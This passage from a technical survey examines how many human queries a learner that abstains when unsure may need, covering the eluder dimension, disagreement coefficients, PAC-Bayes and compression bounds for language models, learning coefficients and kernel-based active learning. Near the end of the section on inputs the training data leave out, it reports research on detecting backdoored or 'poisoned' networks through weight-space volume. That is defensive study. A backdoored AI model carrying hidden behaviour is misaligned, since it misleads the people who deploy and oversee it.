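SAGE's extra errors are those it makes beyond the errors of a predictor that knows f*. With high probability, f* is among the functions in step 2, so whenever SAGE doesn't query, its prediction has the same sign as f*. All the extra errors therefore occur in rounds when it queries. If SAGE gets the sign wrong on an input with a margin above ε, its estimate is off by more than ε. The regression regret limits how often that can happen, and this limit doesn't depend on the eluder dimension.

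Accurate prediction alone does not guarantee few queries. When the true margin exceeds ε, SAGE queries only if Δₜ is above ε/3, so some plausible function must still differ substantially from the estimate. The eluder dimension limits how many different inputs can leave such a function plausible. Because the answers are noisy, each of these inputs may also need many queries. Suppose a plausible function differs from the estimates by 0.4 at one input and agrees with them elsewhere, and the threshold Ψ for discarding it is 1,600. Each query at that input adds 0.16 to the sum of squared differences, so SAGE needs 10,000 queries there to discard the function.

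The next table is for a billion rounds, assuming a margin above 0.2 in every round and a regression regret of d ln T. A ReLU has only one more parameter than a linear function, so the same order of regret applies to both. The eluder dimensions come from the previous table, and the figures again omit the guarantees' constant and logarithmic factors.

| Inputs (d) | Regression regret | Bound on extra errors | Bound on queries, linear functions | Bound on queries, one ReLU |
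|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 207 | 1,000 | 190,000 | at least 520 million |
| 100 | 2,070 | 10,000 | 19 million | at least 5 × 10⁵⁴ |
| 784 | 16,200 | 81,000 | 1.2 billion | at least 4 × 10^397 |

For 784 inputs, SAGE's error bound is below 0.01% of rounds, but its query bound is vacuous even for linear functions. A run about twice as long would make the query bound useful for linear functions, though no possible run is long enough for the ReLU.

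In practice, SAGE's approach can need far fewer queries. Sekhari and colleagues tested a version for imitation learning, with neural networks as the function class, by having it balance a pole on a moving cart. It performed as well as methods that query passively, but used far fewer queries. For networks, though, Δₜ has to be approximated, and the theorem covers only the exact value.

### What the star number rules out

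Sekhari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, remove the eluder dimension from the query bound and leave something like Reg/ε². Their lower bound uses a version of the star number in which each rival reverses the prediction at its own input. If this number is s and the margin is ζ, any algorithm that always keeps its extra errors to order ζT/s must make on the order of s/ζ² queries on some problem. This holds even if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

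In one example with T rounds, the class has √T functions, and any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries makes at least √T extra errors on some problem. Over a million rounds, an algorithm must therefore make at least 1,000 queries or risk at least 1,000 extra errors, although the class has only 1,000 functions and the natural logarithm of its size is about 7.

In the lock example, suppose each round presents one of 1,000 strings at random. A learner that never asks about string 700 receives it about 1,000 times in a million rounds. If that string is the positive one, the learner is wrong every time, because nobody reports its mistakes.

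This lower bound doesn't prove that a learner needs 10^392 queries in a billion rounds, because with s that large, the theorem covers only algorithms whose expected number of extra errors is almost zero. An adversary is more effective with fewer caps. If it draws its inputs from a million centres, each appears about 1,000 times in a billion rounds, so a learner that must stay well below 1,000 errors has to ask about nearly every centre. That is about a million queries, or 0.1% of the rounds, which is a large number but far below the upper bound in the table.

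The lower bound also leaves a gap for classes like thresholds, whose star number is 2 no matter how large their eluder dimension is. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example with numerical outputs. The gap doesn't help for ReLUs, because the caps form a star.

### Disagreement on independent inputs

The eluder dimension assumes that an adversary chooses the order of the inputs. If the inputs are instead independent draws from one distribution, a smaller quantity can replace it, the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. It compares how wrong the remaining classifiers can be with how often they disagree. For each ε, the relevant classifiers are those that differ from the true one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The fraction of inputs on which at least one of them differs from the true one is divided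 by ε, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all ε above some minimum.

Suppose loads are spread evenly between 0 and 5 tonnes, and the limit can be anywhere in that range. If the true limit is 3 tonnes, the rules that are wrong about at most 1% of loads have limits between 2.95 and 3.05. Some of these rules disagree with the truth on loads between those limits, which make up 2% of all loads, so the ratio is 2. An adversary could force endless queries by choosing loads ever closer to the limit, but random loads rarely fall there. After t random loads, the surviving rules are typically wrong on a fraction of order 1/t, so the chance of a query is also of order 1/t, and the expected number of queries over T loads grows only like log T.

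In the lock problem, at most one of a million equally likely strings opens a lock. If none does, each rival rule is wrong about only one string, but together the rivals disagree with the truth on every string. The coefficient is therefore a million, so random inputs don't solve this problem, although they do solve the threshold problem.

Sekhari and colleagues give a version of SAGE for independent inputs with the same error bound, in which a disagreement coefficient for numerical scores replaces the eluder dimension. This coefficient is the largest possible value of

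(ε²/β²) × P(some f has |f(x) − f*(x)| > ε and is within β of f* on average),

where "on average" means the root-mean-square difference. The maximum is over ε, β and the distribution of inputs. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) reports that the square of the star number bounds this coefficient, apart from other factors, as does the eluder dimension. For thresholds it therefore stays small.

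For a single ReLU, the ratio ε²/β² can still be exponentially large. Suppose the distribution is spread evenly over N cap centres. Each cap function's mean squared difference from zero, β², is then only ε²/N, but at every centre one of these functions reaches ε. The ratio is therefore N, which can be 10^392.

A real distribution might be much easier than this. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) studies what can be proved about the coefficient for networks. For classifiers, the coefficient is at most 1/ε by definition, but when it is that large, selective querying has no proven advantage over labelling every input. If the inputs come from a countable set, the coefficient grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε shrinks.

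The coefficient is constant under a much stronger condition. The inputs must fall into connected clusters, with very little probability in the smallest ones, and the true probability of a positive label must stay away from 1/2 throughout. The learner also discards every network whose output comes too close to 1/2 on these inputs. Because a network's output is continuous, the remaining networks can't change their predicted label within a cluster without crossing 1/2, so each cluster behaves like a single input. This excludes exactly the problematic networks, which label a small region differently from the rest of its cluster. The condition is plausible for well-separated categories but hard to justify when the concern is a rare failure on ordinary-looking inputs.

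For numerical outputs, Zhu and Nowak prove a bound of order (Lr/γ)^d, where L limits the functions' slopes, r is the radius of the input region, γ is the scale at which differences matter and d is the number of inputs. If Lr/γ is 10, the bound is 10^10 for ten inputs and 10^784 for a small image with 784 pixels. They also show that some exponential dependence on d is unavoidable. Even if the true probability comes from a single ReLU plus a constant and the inputs are drawn independently, any learner may need γ^(−cd) labels for some positive constant c. This includes learners that can abstain for a penalty slightly below that of a random guess. Zhu and Nowak call for a comprehensive study of the coefficient for networks.

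Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to the number of queries a learner needs. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that querying at every disagreement is sometimes suboptimal because some disagreements are not worth resolving. A disagreement coefficient that is small under one distribution may also be large under the distribution of inputs seen in deployment.

### Newer measures

Recent work has tried to reduce the eluder dimension by counting fewer functions. *Eluder dimension: localise it!* (2026) shows that for a sigmoid the dimension can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. Most of the functions that cause this growth are far from the true function, so the paper counts only functions near the true one. This gives better regret bounds for bandits, which are problems where a learner chooses actions and sees only their rewards.

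However, the learner first has to reach that neighbourhood. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) objects that the method moves the difficulty into an opaque second term that can grow in proportion to T. A query bound with such a term would be vacuous by the first yardstick, the number of rounds.

Other results still depend on the eluder dimension but improve other parts of the bounds. Analyses based on the disagreement coefficient usually contain a factor of log(1/ε), where ε here is the accuracy the learner must reach. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) replaces the coefficient with the eluder dimension and obtains a number of labels that doesn't grow as the required accuracy increases. This is an improvement for classes with a small eluder dimension, but for a ReLU the constant may be exponential in d. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026), also about bandits, finds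 that even for finite classes, the amount of exploration needed depends on the eluder dimension as well as the number of functions.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the eluder dimension for policies, but bases most of its theory on how well the available data cover the situations that matter. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) looks for the best possible query schedule, instead of bounding a particular algorithm, for half-spaces in high dimension d. These are the functions a single threshold neuron computes, and learning them to accuracy 1 − ε can take as few as order d log(1/ε) queries. Because this accuracy is measured on average, a learner can reach it without examining a rare cap.

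## Can compressibility or prior mass stand in for raw size?

Trained networks usually predict new data far better than their number of weights would suggest. One likely reason is that many different weight settings compute the same simple functions. If the true function is simple, the settings that compute it may together have a much larger prior mass w than any single setting. This idea has led to meaningful guarantees on the average error of language models with tens of billions of weights. Those guarantees depend on log(1/w), but the query bounds grow at least in proportion to 1/w, so they remain unusable because 1/w has hundreds of digits even on optimistic estimates for networks.

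### Weight settings that compute the same function

A network with 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a yes-or-no output has 1,002,001 adjustable numbers, including thresholds. At 16 bits each, they have about 2^(16 million) possible settings. If every setting is equally likely, a function's prior mass is the share of settings that compute it.

Swapping two hidden units together with their connections gives a new setting but leaves the function unchanged. A thousand units can be ordered in 1000! ways, or about 2^8,530, so up to that many settings compute the same function. This symmetry therefore removes up to about 8,530 bits from a total of 16 million, or 0.05%. If the units are ReLUs, doubling a unit's incoming weights and threshold while halving its outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged. The 16-bit format has room for about 30 doublings, which removes about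 5 more bits per unit, or 5,000 bits in all.

Unused units save far more. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, assume that a narrow "teacher" network computes the true function. If a teacher with ten hidden units is enough, the large network computes the same function when ten of its units match the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. Those 990 units have no effect, so their incoming weights can take any values. Matching the teacher this way fixes 11,011 of the network's numbers and leaves 990,990 free. The prior weight of the true function is therefore at least 2^−176,176, compared with about 2^(−16 million) for a single setting of all the numbers.

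Buzaglo and colleagues use this to analyse a learner called Guess and Check, which draws random settings until one fits all the training data. It has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of independent training examples exceeds

(ln(1/w) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For an error rate of 1% and a δ of 1%, the ten-unit teacher reduces this from about 1.1 billion examples to 12 million.

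The logarithm arises because the learner tries about 1/w settings before it draws a correct one, so it effectively chooses from about 1/w hypotheses. A hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. This probability falls exponentially with N, so the number of examples needed to rule out the bad hypotheses grows only logarithmically with 1/w.

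Nobody knows how narrow a teacher network can be for real tasks. For ResNet18, an image classifier, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their formula would guarantee an error rate of at most 30% on the ImageNet dataset if a teacher with about 241,000 weights existed. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because ordinary training may fail to find it.

Experimental evidence also suggests that random weights favour simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews work in which the probability that random weights produce a function falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description. This simplicity bias makes simple functions much more likely than a uniform choice among all functions would, but it also makes 1/w grow exponentially with the complexity of the true function.

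Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't draw settings at random, so prior mass may not fully explain what it learns. Pakman and colleagues compared gradient descent with typical settings that fit the training images, using small image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 two-valued weights. They estimated the accuracy of these typical settings with a counting method from statistical physics. Gradient descent generally did better, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that Guess and Check gets worse as a network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Effective capacity therefore depends on the training method as well as the architecture, at least for wide networks and small datasets.

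### Guarantees on average error

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks can memorize randomly assigned labels, even though the same kind of network generalizes well when trained on real ones. The hypothesis class therefore contains functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. A bound that depends only on the size of the class can't distinguish these functions from the ones that training finds.

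Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, stresses that the classical bounds are still correct. They are worst-case results, and some functions a network can express do take that much data to learn. Skalse suggests adding a prior over functions so that a guarantee can reflect which functions are likely to come up.

PAC-Bayes bounds use such a prior. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In the simplest version, the designer gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over m independent examples, every hypothesis then satisfies

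true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the training error is very likely close to the true error. To cover all hypotheses at once, the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among them in proportion to P(h). A hypothesis with a smaller share needs a wider margin, but the share affects the margin only through its logarithm.

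The full PAC-Bayes version applies to a network whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far that distribution is from the prior. Dziugaite and Roy used this version in 2017 to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples.

Compression provides a convenient prior. If a trained network can be compressed to C bits, a prior can give it a probability of roughly 2^−C. The bound then improves with any shorter description that keeps the training error low. These bounds don't need realizability, because P(h) here is the prior probability of the trained network, which may differ from the true function.

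Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first such bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Their main example was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights. They compressed it severely by training only a small number of coordinates, which a fixed random formula converts into changes to the weights. The bound guarantees that the model predicts the wrong next token at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Without this compression, the bound was 100%. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

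Those bounds counted each document as one example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count each token instead, which makes m far larger. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use Meta's LLaMA2 models as released, except for rounding each weight to about 2 bits. The table's two middle columns are rough calculations from the formula above, assuming exactly 2 bits per weight.

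| Model | Compressed size | Penalty for complexity | Guaranteed next-token error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 14 billion bits | 6 percentage points | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 26 billion bits | 9 percentage points | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 140 billion bits | 20 percentage points | 58.26% |

The largest model has the weakest guarantee because its extra accuracy doesn't make up for its larger penalty. Even so, all three bounds are far below the error rate of random guessing.

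*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger bound whose main penalty is proportional to C/m, instead of the square root of C/m as in earlier bounds. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per weight, the expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that guesses at random has a loss of about 11 nats.

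They also estimate how much information a model has absorbed by adding up how far its loss during training exceeded its final loss. In Pythia, a family of open language models, this estimate is about 600,000 × √N bits for a model with N weights. The estimate exceeds the 4-bit compressed size of the models they tested, but it grows more slowly and should fall below that size at around 20 to 30 billion weights. If the trend continued, a model with a trillion weights would have absorbed about 0.6 bits per weight.

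*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead measures complexity by counting the internal features a model uses. Its bound for Google's Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits per token, below the 17.97 for random guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this type of guarantee to models trained by reinforcement learning.

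### The learning coefficient

Rounding weights to a few bits may miss much of a network's redundancy. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, tries to measure this redundancy directly. It considers the settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible, and examines how quickly their share of all settings shrinks as ε gets smaller. For small ε, this share is about

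c × ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and c is a constant that depends on the model.

Three models with two weights, a and b, show what λ measures:

- If the excess loss is a² + b², the settings within ε of the best form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1.
- If the excess loss is a², then b has no effect. The settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.
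- If the excess loss is a⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum. The strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

In a model without redundancy, each weight adds 1/2 to λ, so a model with d weights has λ = d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ replaces d/2 as the measure of complexity for models like neural networks, and that λ is smaller than d/2 whenever a curve or surface of settings is optimal.

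With n data points, a learner can distinguish differences in loss of about 1/n, so the prior mass near the truth shrinks like n^−λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a suitable code can describe the true model, to the precision the data justify, in about λ ln n nats. A Bayesian learner's expected excess loss is about λ/n. Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference also gives more weight to those with a smaller λ, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. *Math for AI safety* lists as a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

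Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and got values in the hundreds. Without redundancy, the largest model would have a λ of about 3.4 billion. The estimates also tracked compressibility. Over long stretches of training, the number of distinct values each weight needed after rounding rose almost linearly with the estimated λ.

However, Urdshals and colleagues list these values as unrealistic. Their sampling method has not been proven accurate for networks like these. Its results also depend on a temperature setting, which affects how far the sampled networks stray from the trained one, and the setting that theory recommends makes the estimates unstable. At the setting they chose, if the loss is per token, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' average loss was about 3.3 nats higher than the trained network's, so they predict much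 worse.

A rough calculation also suggests that the estimates of λ are too low. With λ = 300 and 100 billion training tokens, λ ln n is about 7,600 nats, or 1.4 kilobytes. A language model stores far more information than that, so either λ is much larger or the constant c, which this calculation ignores, accounts for most of the information. Exact values for small networks would help check the estimates. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on some of these values.

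*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) tries to measure prior mass directly. Scherlis and Belrose measured how far they could move from a trained network's weights in random directions before its predictions changed by an average of 0.01 nats. They used these distances to estimate the chance that randomly initialized weights would fall in the same region. For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the chance was about 1 in 10^(360 million).

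That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 that would be enough to store each one. The figure is high partly because the method often gives only a lower limit on the region's size. It also depends on how likely random initialization is to produce weights of the size that training reached.

The region shrank with the tolerance about as fast as it would if λ were d/2, or 15 million for this model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this is because they required similar predictions, not merely similar loss, or because of their prior. The two methods therefore give very different estimates of redundancy in the same family of models, and no reliable value of w is available for a trained language model.

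### Turning bits back into queries

The works above concern average error and compression, and they don't derive query bounds. The consequences for abstention in this section are inferences from their figures.

As Christiano's example showed, a query bound that depends only on w can't be much better than 1/w. To get a query bound from an estimate of log(1/w), we have to exponentiate the estimate. Suppose λ is 100, which is at the low end of the Pythia estimates, n is a million, and the constant c is 1. Then log(1/w) is about 1,382 nats, and a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss is only about 0.0001 nats, but 1/w is a million to the power of 100, or 10^600.

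The next table compares several prior weights. The third column uses the formula for Guess and Check, with a 1% error rate and a 1% chance of failure.

| Basis for the prior weight | log₂(1/w) | Random examples for 1% error | 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting of the million-weight network | 16.03 million | 1.1 billion | 10^4,826,000 |
| The same, after merging reordered units | 16.02 million | 1.1 billion | 10^4,824,000 |
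| A teacher with ten hidden units | 176,000 | 12 million | 10^53,000 |
| λ = 100 and n = 1 million | 1,990 | 140,000 | 10^600 |
| A prompt of ten tokens | 156 | 12,000 | 10^47 |
| A budget of 10 million queries | 23 | 3,200 | 10^7 |

Prompts form a much smaller class. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies guarantees for choosing a language model's prompt while its weights stay fixed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible ten-token prompts. About 12,000 examples are enough to choose one with a low average error, but a query bound of 10^47 is still vacuous.

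The last row works backwards from a bound of 10 million queries, which leaves only 23 bits to describe the truth, less than two 16-bit weights. Better compression is therefore unlikely to help. If we treat the 2-bit version of LLaMA2-7B as the truth, 1/w is about 10^(4.2 billion). Making the model another thousand times smaller would still give 10^(4.2 million).

Longer runs don't help either. If the learner's precision improves with the data, 1/w grows like n^λ. Ignoring the constant factor, this exceeds the number of rounds n whenever λ is above 1, and an ordinary model with no redundancy reaches λ = 1 with two weights. Fixing the tolerance would stop 1/w from growing, but with λ = 100 and an excess loss of up to 0.05, it would still be about 10^130.

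One of Skalse's suggestions has the same problem. It would let the amount of data a learner needs grow polynomially in 1/P(c), where P(c) is the prior probability of the true function. This is more than is needed to bound average error, since logarithmic growth in 1/P(c) is enough. A neural network would need an impossibly large amount of data under the polynomial bound.

A reasonable reply is that 1/w is only a worst case. In the travel-agency experiment, the imitator made far fewer than 1/w queries, because each answer gave evidence against many models at once.

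Buzaglo and colleagues' results support this reply for typical inputs. They prove that, with enough data, almost all of the settings that fit the training examples are accurate. In the example with the ten-unit teacher, once the learner has seen 20 million examples, settings with an error rate of 1% or more almost certainly make up less than one part in 10^5,600 of those that fit the data. If the settings that fit voted on each new input, at least 99% of the votes would be correct on average. A learner that queried only when the vote was close would therefore rarely query.

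But such a learner would have to ignore small minorities of settings. On a rare input, most of the accurate settings could make the same mistake, leaving the settings that compute the true function with only a tiny share of the vote. A learner that must never err has to account for this minority, so the threshold in Cohen and colleagues' theorem has to be smaller than w. With w = 10^−600, the imitator could ignore almost nothing until the data had made rival settings extremely improbable.

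Simplicity bias may also give the rivals less weight, since a network needs extra machinery to copy the truth and then deviate, just as a program needs extra code. How much this helps depends on the ratio of a rival's prior mass to the truth's, and neither λ nor the compressed size of the trained network measures that ratio.

### Inputs that the training data leave out

Using prior mass in a query bound has a second problem. Many of the estimates treat two networks as equivalent if they behave alike on ordinary data, even if they disagree elsewhere. This makes w larger, but a learner that treats such networks as one hypothesis can't tell when to query on the rare inputs where they disagree.

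Scherlis and Belrose found a clear case of this in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Some pixels were blank in every image they used to compare networks, so the weights attached to those pixels didn't affect the comparison. The region of equivalent networks was infinitely long in those directions, which is one reason they measured it with a probability distribution instead of ordinary volume.

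In a network with 1,000 hidden units and 16-bit weights, one such pixel would have 16,000 bits of unconstrained weights. Networks that differ only in these weights would count as equivalent, but their outputs could differ on a new image with a stray mark on that pixel. A cautious learner should query on that image, and it can do so only if it tracks those differences.

Averages can hide disagreements even on data included in the comparison. In the test of the Pythia model, the tolerance was an average of 0.01 nats over 10,926 tokens, so a network could differ from the original by 10 nats on one token in a thousand, agree everywhere else, and still count as equivalent. A sample this small will also usually miss inputs that occur only once in a million tokens.

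The guarantees for language models have similar limits. The 2024 bound by Lotfi and colleagues covers newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the training data, but it doesn't cover new contexts. They argue that the bounded quantity is still informative because it correlates closely with accuracy on other tasks across several GPT-2 models. This correlation is evidence about typical performance, but a catastrophe could occur in a context unlike any in the data. Skalse likewise notes that the PAC framework assumes no distribution shift, and therefore that anything rare in training is also rare in deployment.

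Some redundancy exists whatever the choice of data. Reordering hidden units never changes a network's output. The settings in the ten-unit teacher example also match the teacher on every possible input, because the spare units are disconnected from the output. Buzaglo and colleagues' definition requires agreement only on the data distribution, but their lower limit on w in this example also holds for a definition that requires agreement on every input. A learner could therefore safely merge these settings into one hypothesis, but 1/w could still be as large as 10^53,000.

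A designer could also add unusual inputs to the data used for the comparison. For the digit classifier, these could be images with stray marks in random places. Networks that respond differently to the marks would no longer count as equivalent, so w would fall. But the added inputs would cover only the kinds the designer thinks of, and average error would still give little weight to the rarest.

Prior mass measured on ordinary data can still provide some evidence about a network's behaviour on other data. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. They found that this "poisoned" network occupied a smaller region of weight space than a normally trained one, even when they measured the regions using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope that such measurements will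 eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour. An operator could use them to notice that a network is suspiciously complex, but not to identify the inputs on which it should ask for help.

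## Do kernel or smoothness assumptions give networks usable query bounds?

Proving a useful query bound for a network requires an assumption about the true function, and researchers have mainly tried two kinds. Kernel results treat a very wide network as a linear model, where each answer is far more informative. Their bounds can be small when the data have few effective dimensions and the true function suits the kernel, but they apply only to networks far wider than any in use. Smoothness results assume that the true answer changes gradually as the input changes. Most of their bounds grow exponentially with the number of coordinates in each input, and they limit only average error, so they allow mistakes on rare inputs.

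### Very wide networks as linear models

Suppose a network starts with random weights W₀ and training changes them slightly, to W. Its output on an input x is then approximately

f(x; W₀) + g(x)·(W − W₀),

where the gradient g(x) lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. This expression is linear in the weights, although it can be a complicated function of x. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only a little for the network to fit the data, so the approximation stays accurate throughout training.

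The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the similarity of two inputs as the product g(x)·g(x′) in the limit of infinite network width. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) gives its formula for a two-layer ReLU network with inputs of length 1. The similarity is 2 for identical inputs, about 0.94 for inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, 0.32 at a right angle, and 0 for opposite inputs. The learner can use an answer at one input to infer a lot about very similar inputs but little about dissimilar ones.

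With noiseless answers, a linear model needs at most one query per coefficient. A linearized network has one coefficient per weight, so the bound for a network with a billion weights is a billion queries. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) notes that regret bounds for linear bandits have the same problem when applied directly. Its analysis instead uses an effective dimension, which counts only the directions that matter for the inputs the learner sees.

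The calculation starts from a T × T matrix K of the similarities between all T inputs. Its eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, ..., μ_T measure how much the inputs vary along T independent directions. At noise level λ, the effective dimension is

μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) + μ₂/(μ₂ + λ) + ... + μ_T/(μ_T + λ).

A direction counts as almost 1 if its eigenvalue is far above λ and almost 0 if its eigenvalue is far below λ. The table gives an example with 1,000 inputs and λ = 1. Each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the eigenvalues sum to 1,000.

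| Eigenvalue | Number of directions | Contribution to the effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.989 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | 997 | 0.996 in total |

The effective dimension is about 3.9, however many weights the network has. It falls to 1.5 with more noise, at λ = 100. If the inputs were completely dissimilar, all 1,000 eigenvalues would be 1, and the effective dimension at λ = 1 would be 500.

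Many bounds use the information gain G, which is the sum of ln(1 + μ/λ) over all directions. Salgia and colleagues note that G equals the effective dimension up to logarithmic factors. At λ = 1, G is about 15 for the inputs in the table and 693 for the dissimilar ones.

### Querying with a frozen network

Awasthi, Dann and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees*, use the kernel to decide when to query. Each input has an unknown probability of a "yes" answer, and the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Their algorithm works as follows:

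1. It draws random weights and freezes them. They serve only to compute g(x).
2. It fits a linear model to the answers so far, and finds the highest plausible probability of each label on the new input. It predicts the label for which this is higher.
3. It computes an uncertainty B, which is larger for inputs unlike those it has queried.
4. It queries if the highest plausible probability of the predicted label exceeds 1/2 by no more than B.

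Like SAGE, the algorithm queries only when its prediction might be wrong. With high probability, every label it predicts without querying is the more likely one.

The theorem's bound depends on how far the weights must move for the network to match the true function. The function doesn't need to belong to a fixed class, because a wide enough network can match any function on T distinct inputs. The bound captures the required movement through S² = hᵀK⁻¹h, where the vector h lists the true probabilities at all the inputs. S² is the sum of h's squared components along each direction, each divided by that direction's eigenvalue. In the example with 1,000 inputs, if h has a squared length of 250, S² is about 0.28 when h lies entirely along the first direction and 250,000 when it lies entirely along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001.

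A small S² rules out functions that change sharply between similar inputs. If two inputs have a similarity of 0.99, a function that is 0 at one and 1 at the other has an S² of at least 50. But a small S² still allows the lock example, because among 1,000 completely dissimilar inputs, a function that is 1 at one input and 0 elsewhere has an S² of only 1. G makes the bound large in that case, because the learner can't infer anything about the next input from earlier answers.

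The number of queries also depends on how often the answer is close to a coin toss. Awasthi and colleagues assume that the true probability lies within τ of 1/2 on at most a fraction τ^β of inputs. If β is 0, this assumption excludes nothing, and as β grows, the answers become deterministic. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is

queries ≤ [G(G + S²)]^(β/(β+2)) × T^(2/(β+2)).

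When β = 0, this is T, the number of rounds. When answers are deterministic, it is G(G + S²), which is also the regret bound. The next table applies the formula to a billion rounds.

| Situation | G | S² | Queries, β = 1 | Queries, deterministic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data with 20 dimensions under the kernel | 414 | 10 | 56 million | 176,000 |
| Linear functions of 784 coordinates | 16,000 | 10 | 640 million | 260 million |
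| The 20-dimensional data, complex target | 414 | 1 billion | 7.5 billion | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Inputs spread over a sphere in ten dimensions | 126 million | 10 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The first row is the best result so far for a learner that queries whenever its prediction might be wrong. With a confidence parameter of 1%, the explicit constants in Awasthi and colleagues' proof raise the bound from 176,000 queries to about 5.8 million. If some answers are as uncertain as 60–40, the bound becomes about 140 million queries, which would take the hundred reviewers from the first section 12 years to answer.

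### When the kernel bound becomes vacuous

The last two rows of the table exceed the billion rounds. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that all their bounds become vacuous if S² grows in proportion to T, as in the third row. Zhu and Nowak cite this admission when they argue that, before their own work, nobody had shown a case where active learning with networks was provably close to optimal. (Active learning means choosing which inputs to query.)

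In the fourth row, the inputs have too many effective dimensions. For inputs with d coordinates, Salgia and colleagues report that the best known upper bound on a ReLU network's information gain, G, is of order T^((d−1)/d). With d = 10 and T = 1 billion rounds, this is 126 million. The query bound contains G², so it exceeds T once G exceeds √T. This estimate of G reaches √T at d = 2. Smoother activation functions make G smaller, but for activations of the form max(0, u)^j, their rates imply that G² grows more slowly than T only if j is above d/2. For a 784-pixel image, j would have to be at least 393, while an ordinary ReLU has j = 1.

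These are upper bounds on G, so G could be smaller on real data. But Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* that an adversary who fixes the inputs and rewards in advance can make two earlier kernel-based regret bounds grow in proportion to T. Their own regret bounds avoid the effective dimension but still require very wide networks. These bounds are also for bandits and don't limit how often a human is queried.

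*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls it a known issue that the effective dimension can grow on the order of √T, and fixes a finite set of possible inputs so that it stops growing with T. This helps little when a system keeps receiving new inputs, and a learner that memorizes answers could also exploit a finite set.

Width is a separate obstacle because Awasthi and colleagues' proof requires the number of units per layer to grow at least as fast as T⁶, which is 10¹⁸ units for a thousand rounds, before constant factors. They extend the theorem to networks trained by gradient descent, but the analysis still relies on a linear approximation around the network's random initial weights. Computing the infinite-width kernel's predictions directly from their closed formula would avoid the width requirement, but the guarantee would then cover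 only that kernel method, not a trained network.

The designer also has to know S. If the chosen value is too low, B is too small and the learner can be wrong without querying, as the crane program was when none of its rules allowed for wind. To address this, Awasthi and colleagues run copies of the algorithm with S = 1, 2, 4 and so on. If two copies would both predict without a query but disagree, the smaller S must be too low, so the procedure removes that copy. This adds a factor of order log² T to the query bound, or several hundred for a billion rounds. A copy with too small an S can still make confident mistakes before it is removed, and the theorem only limits the total loss from them.

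### Smooth functions and average error

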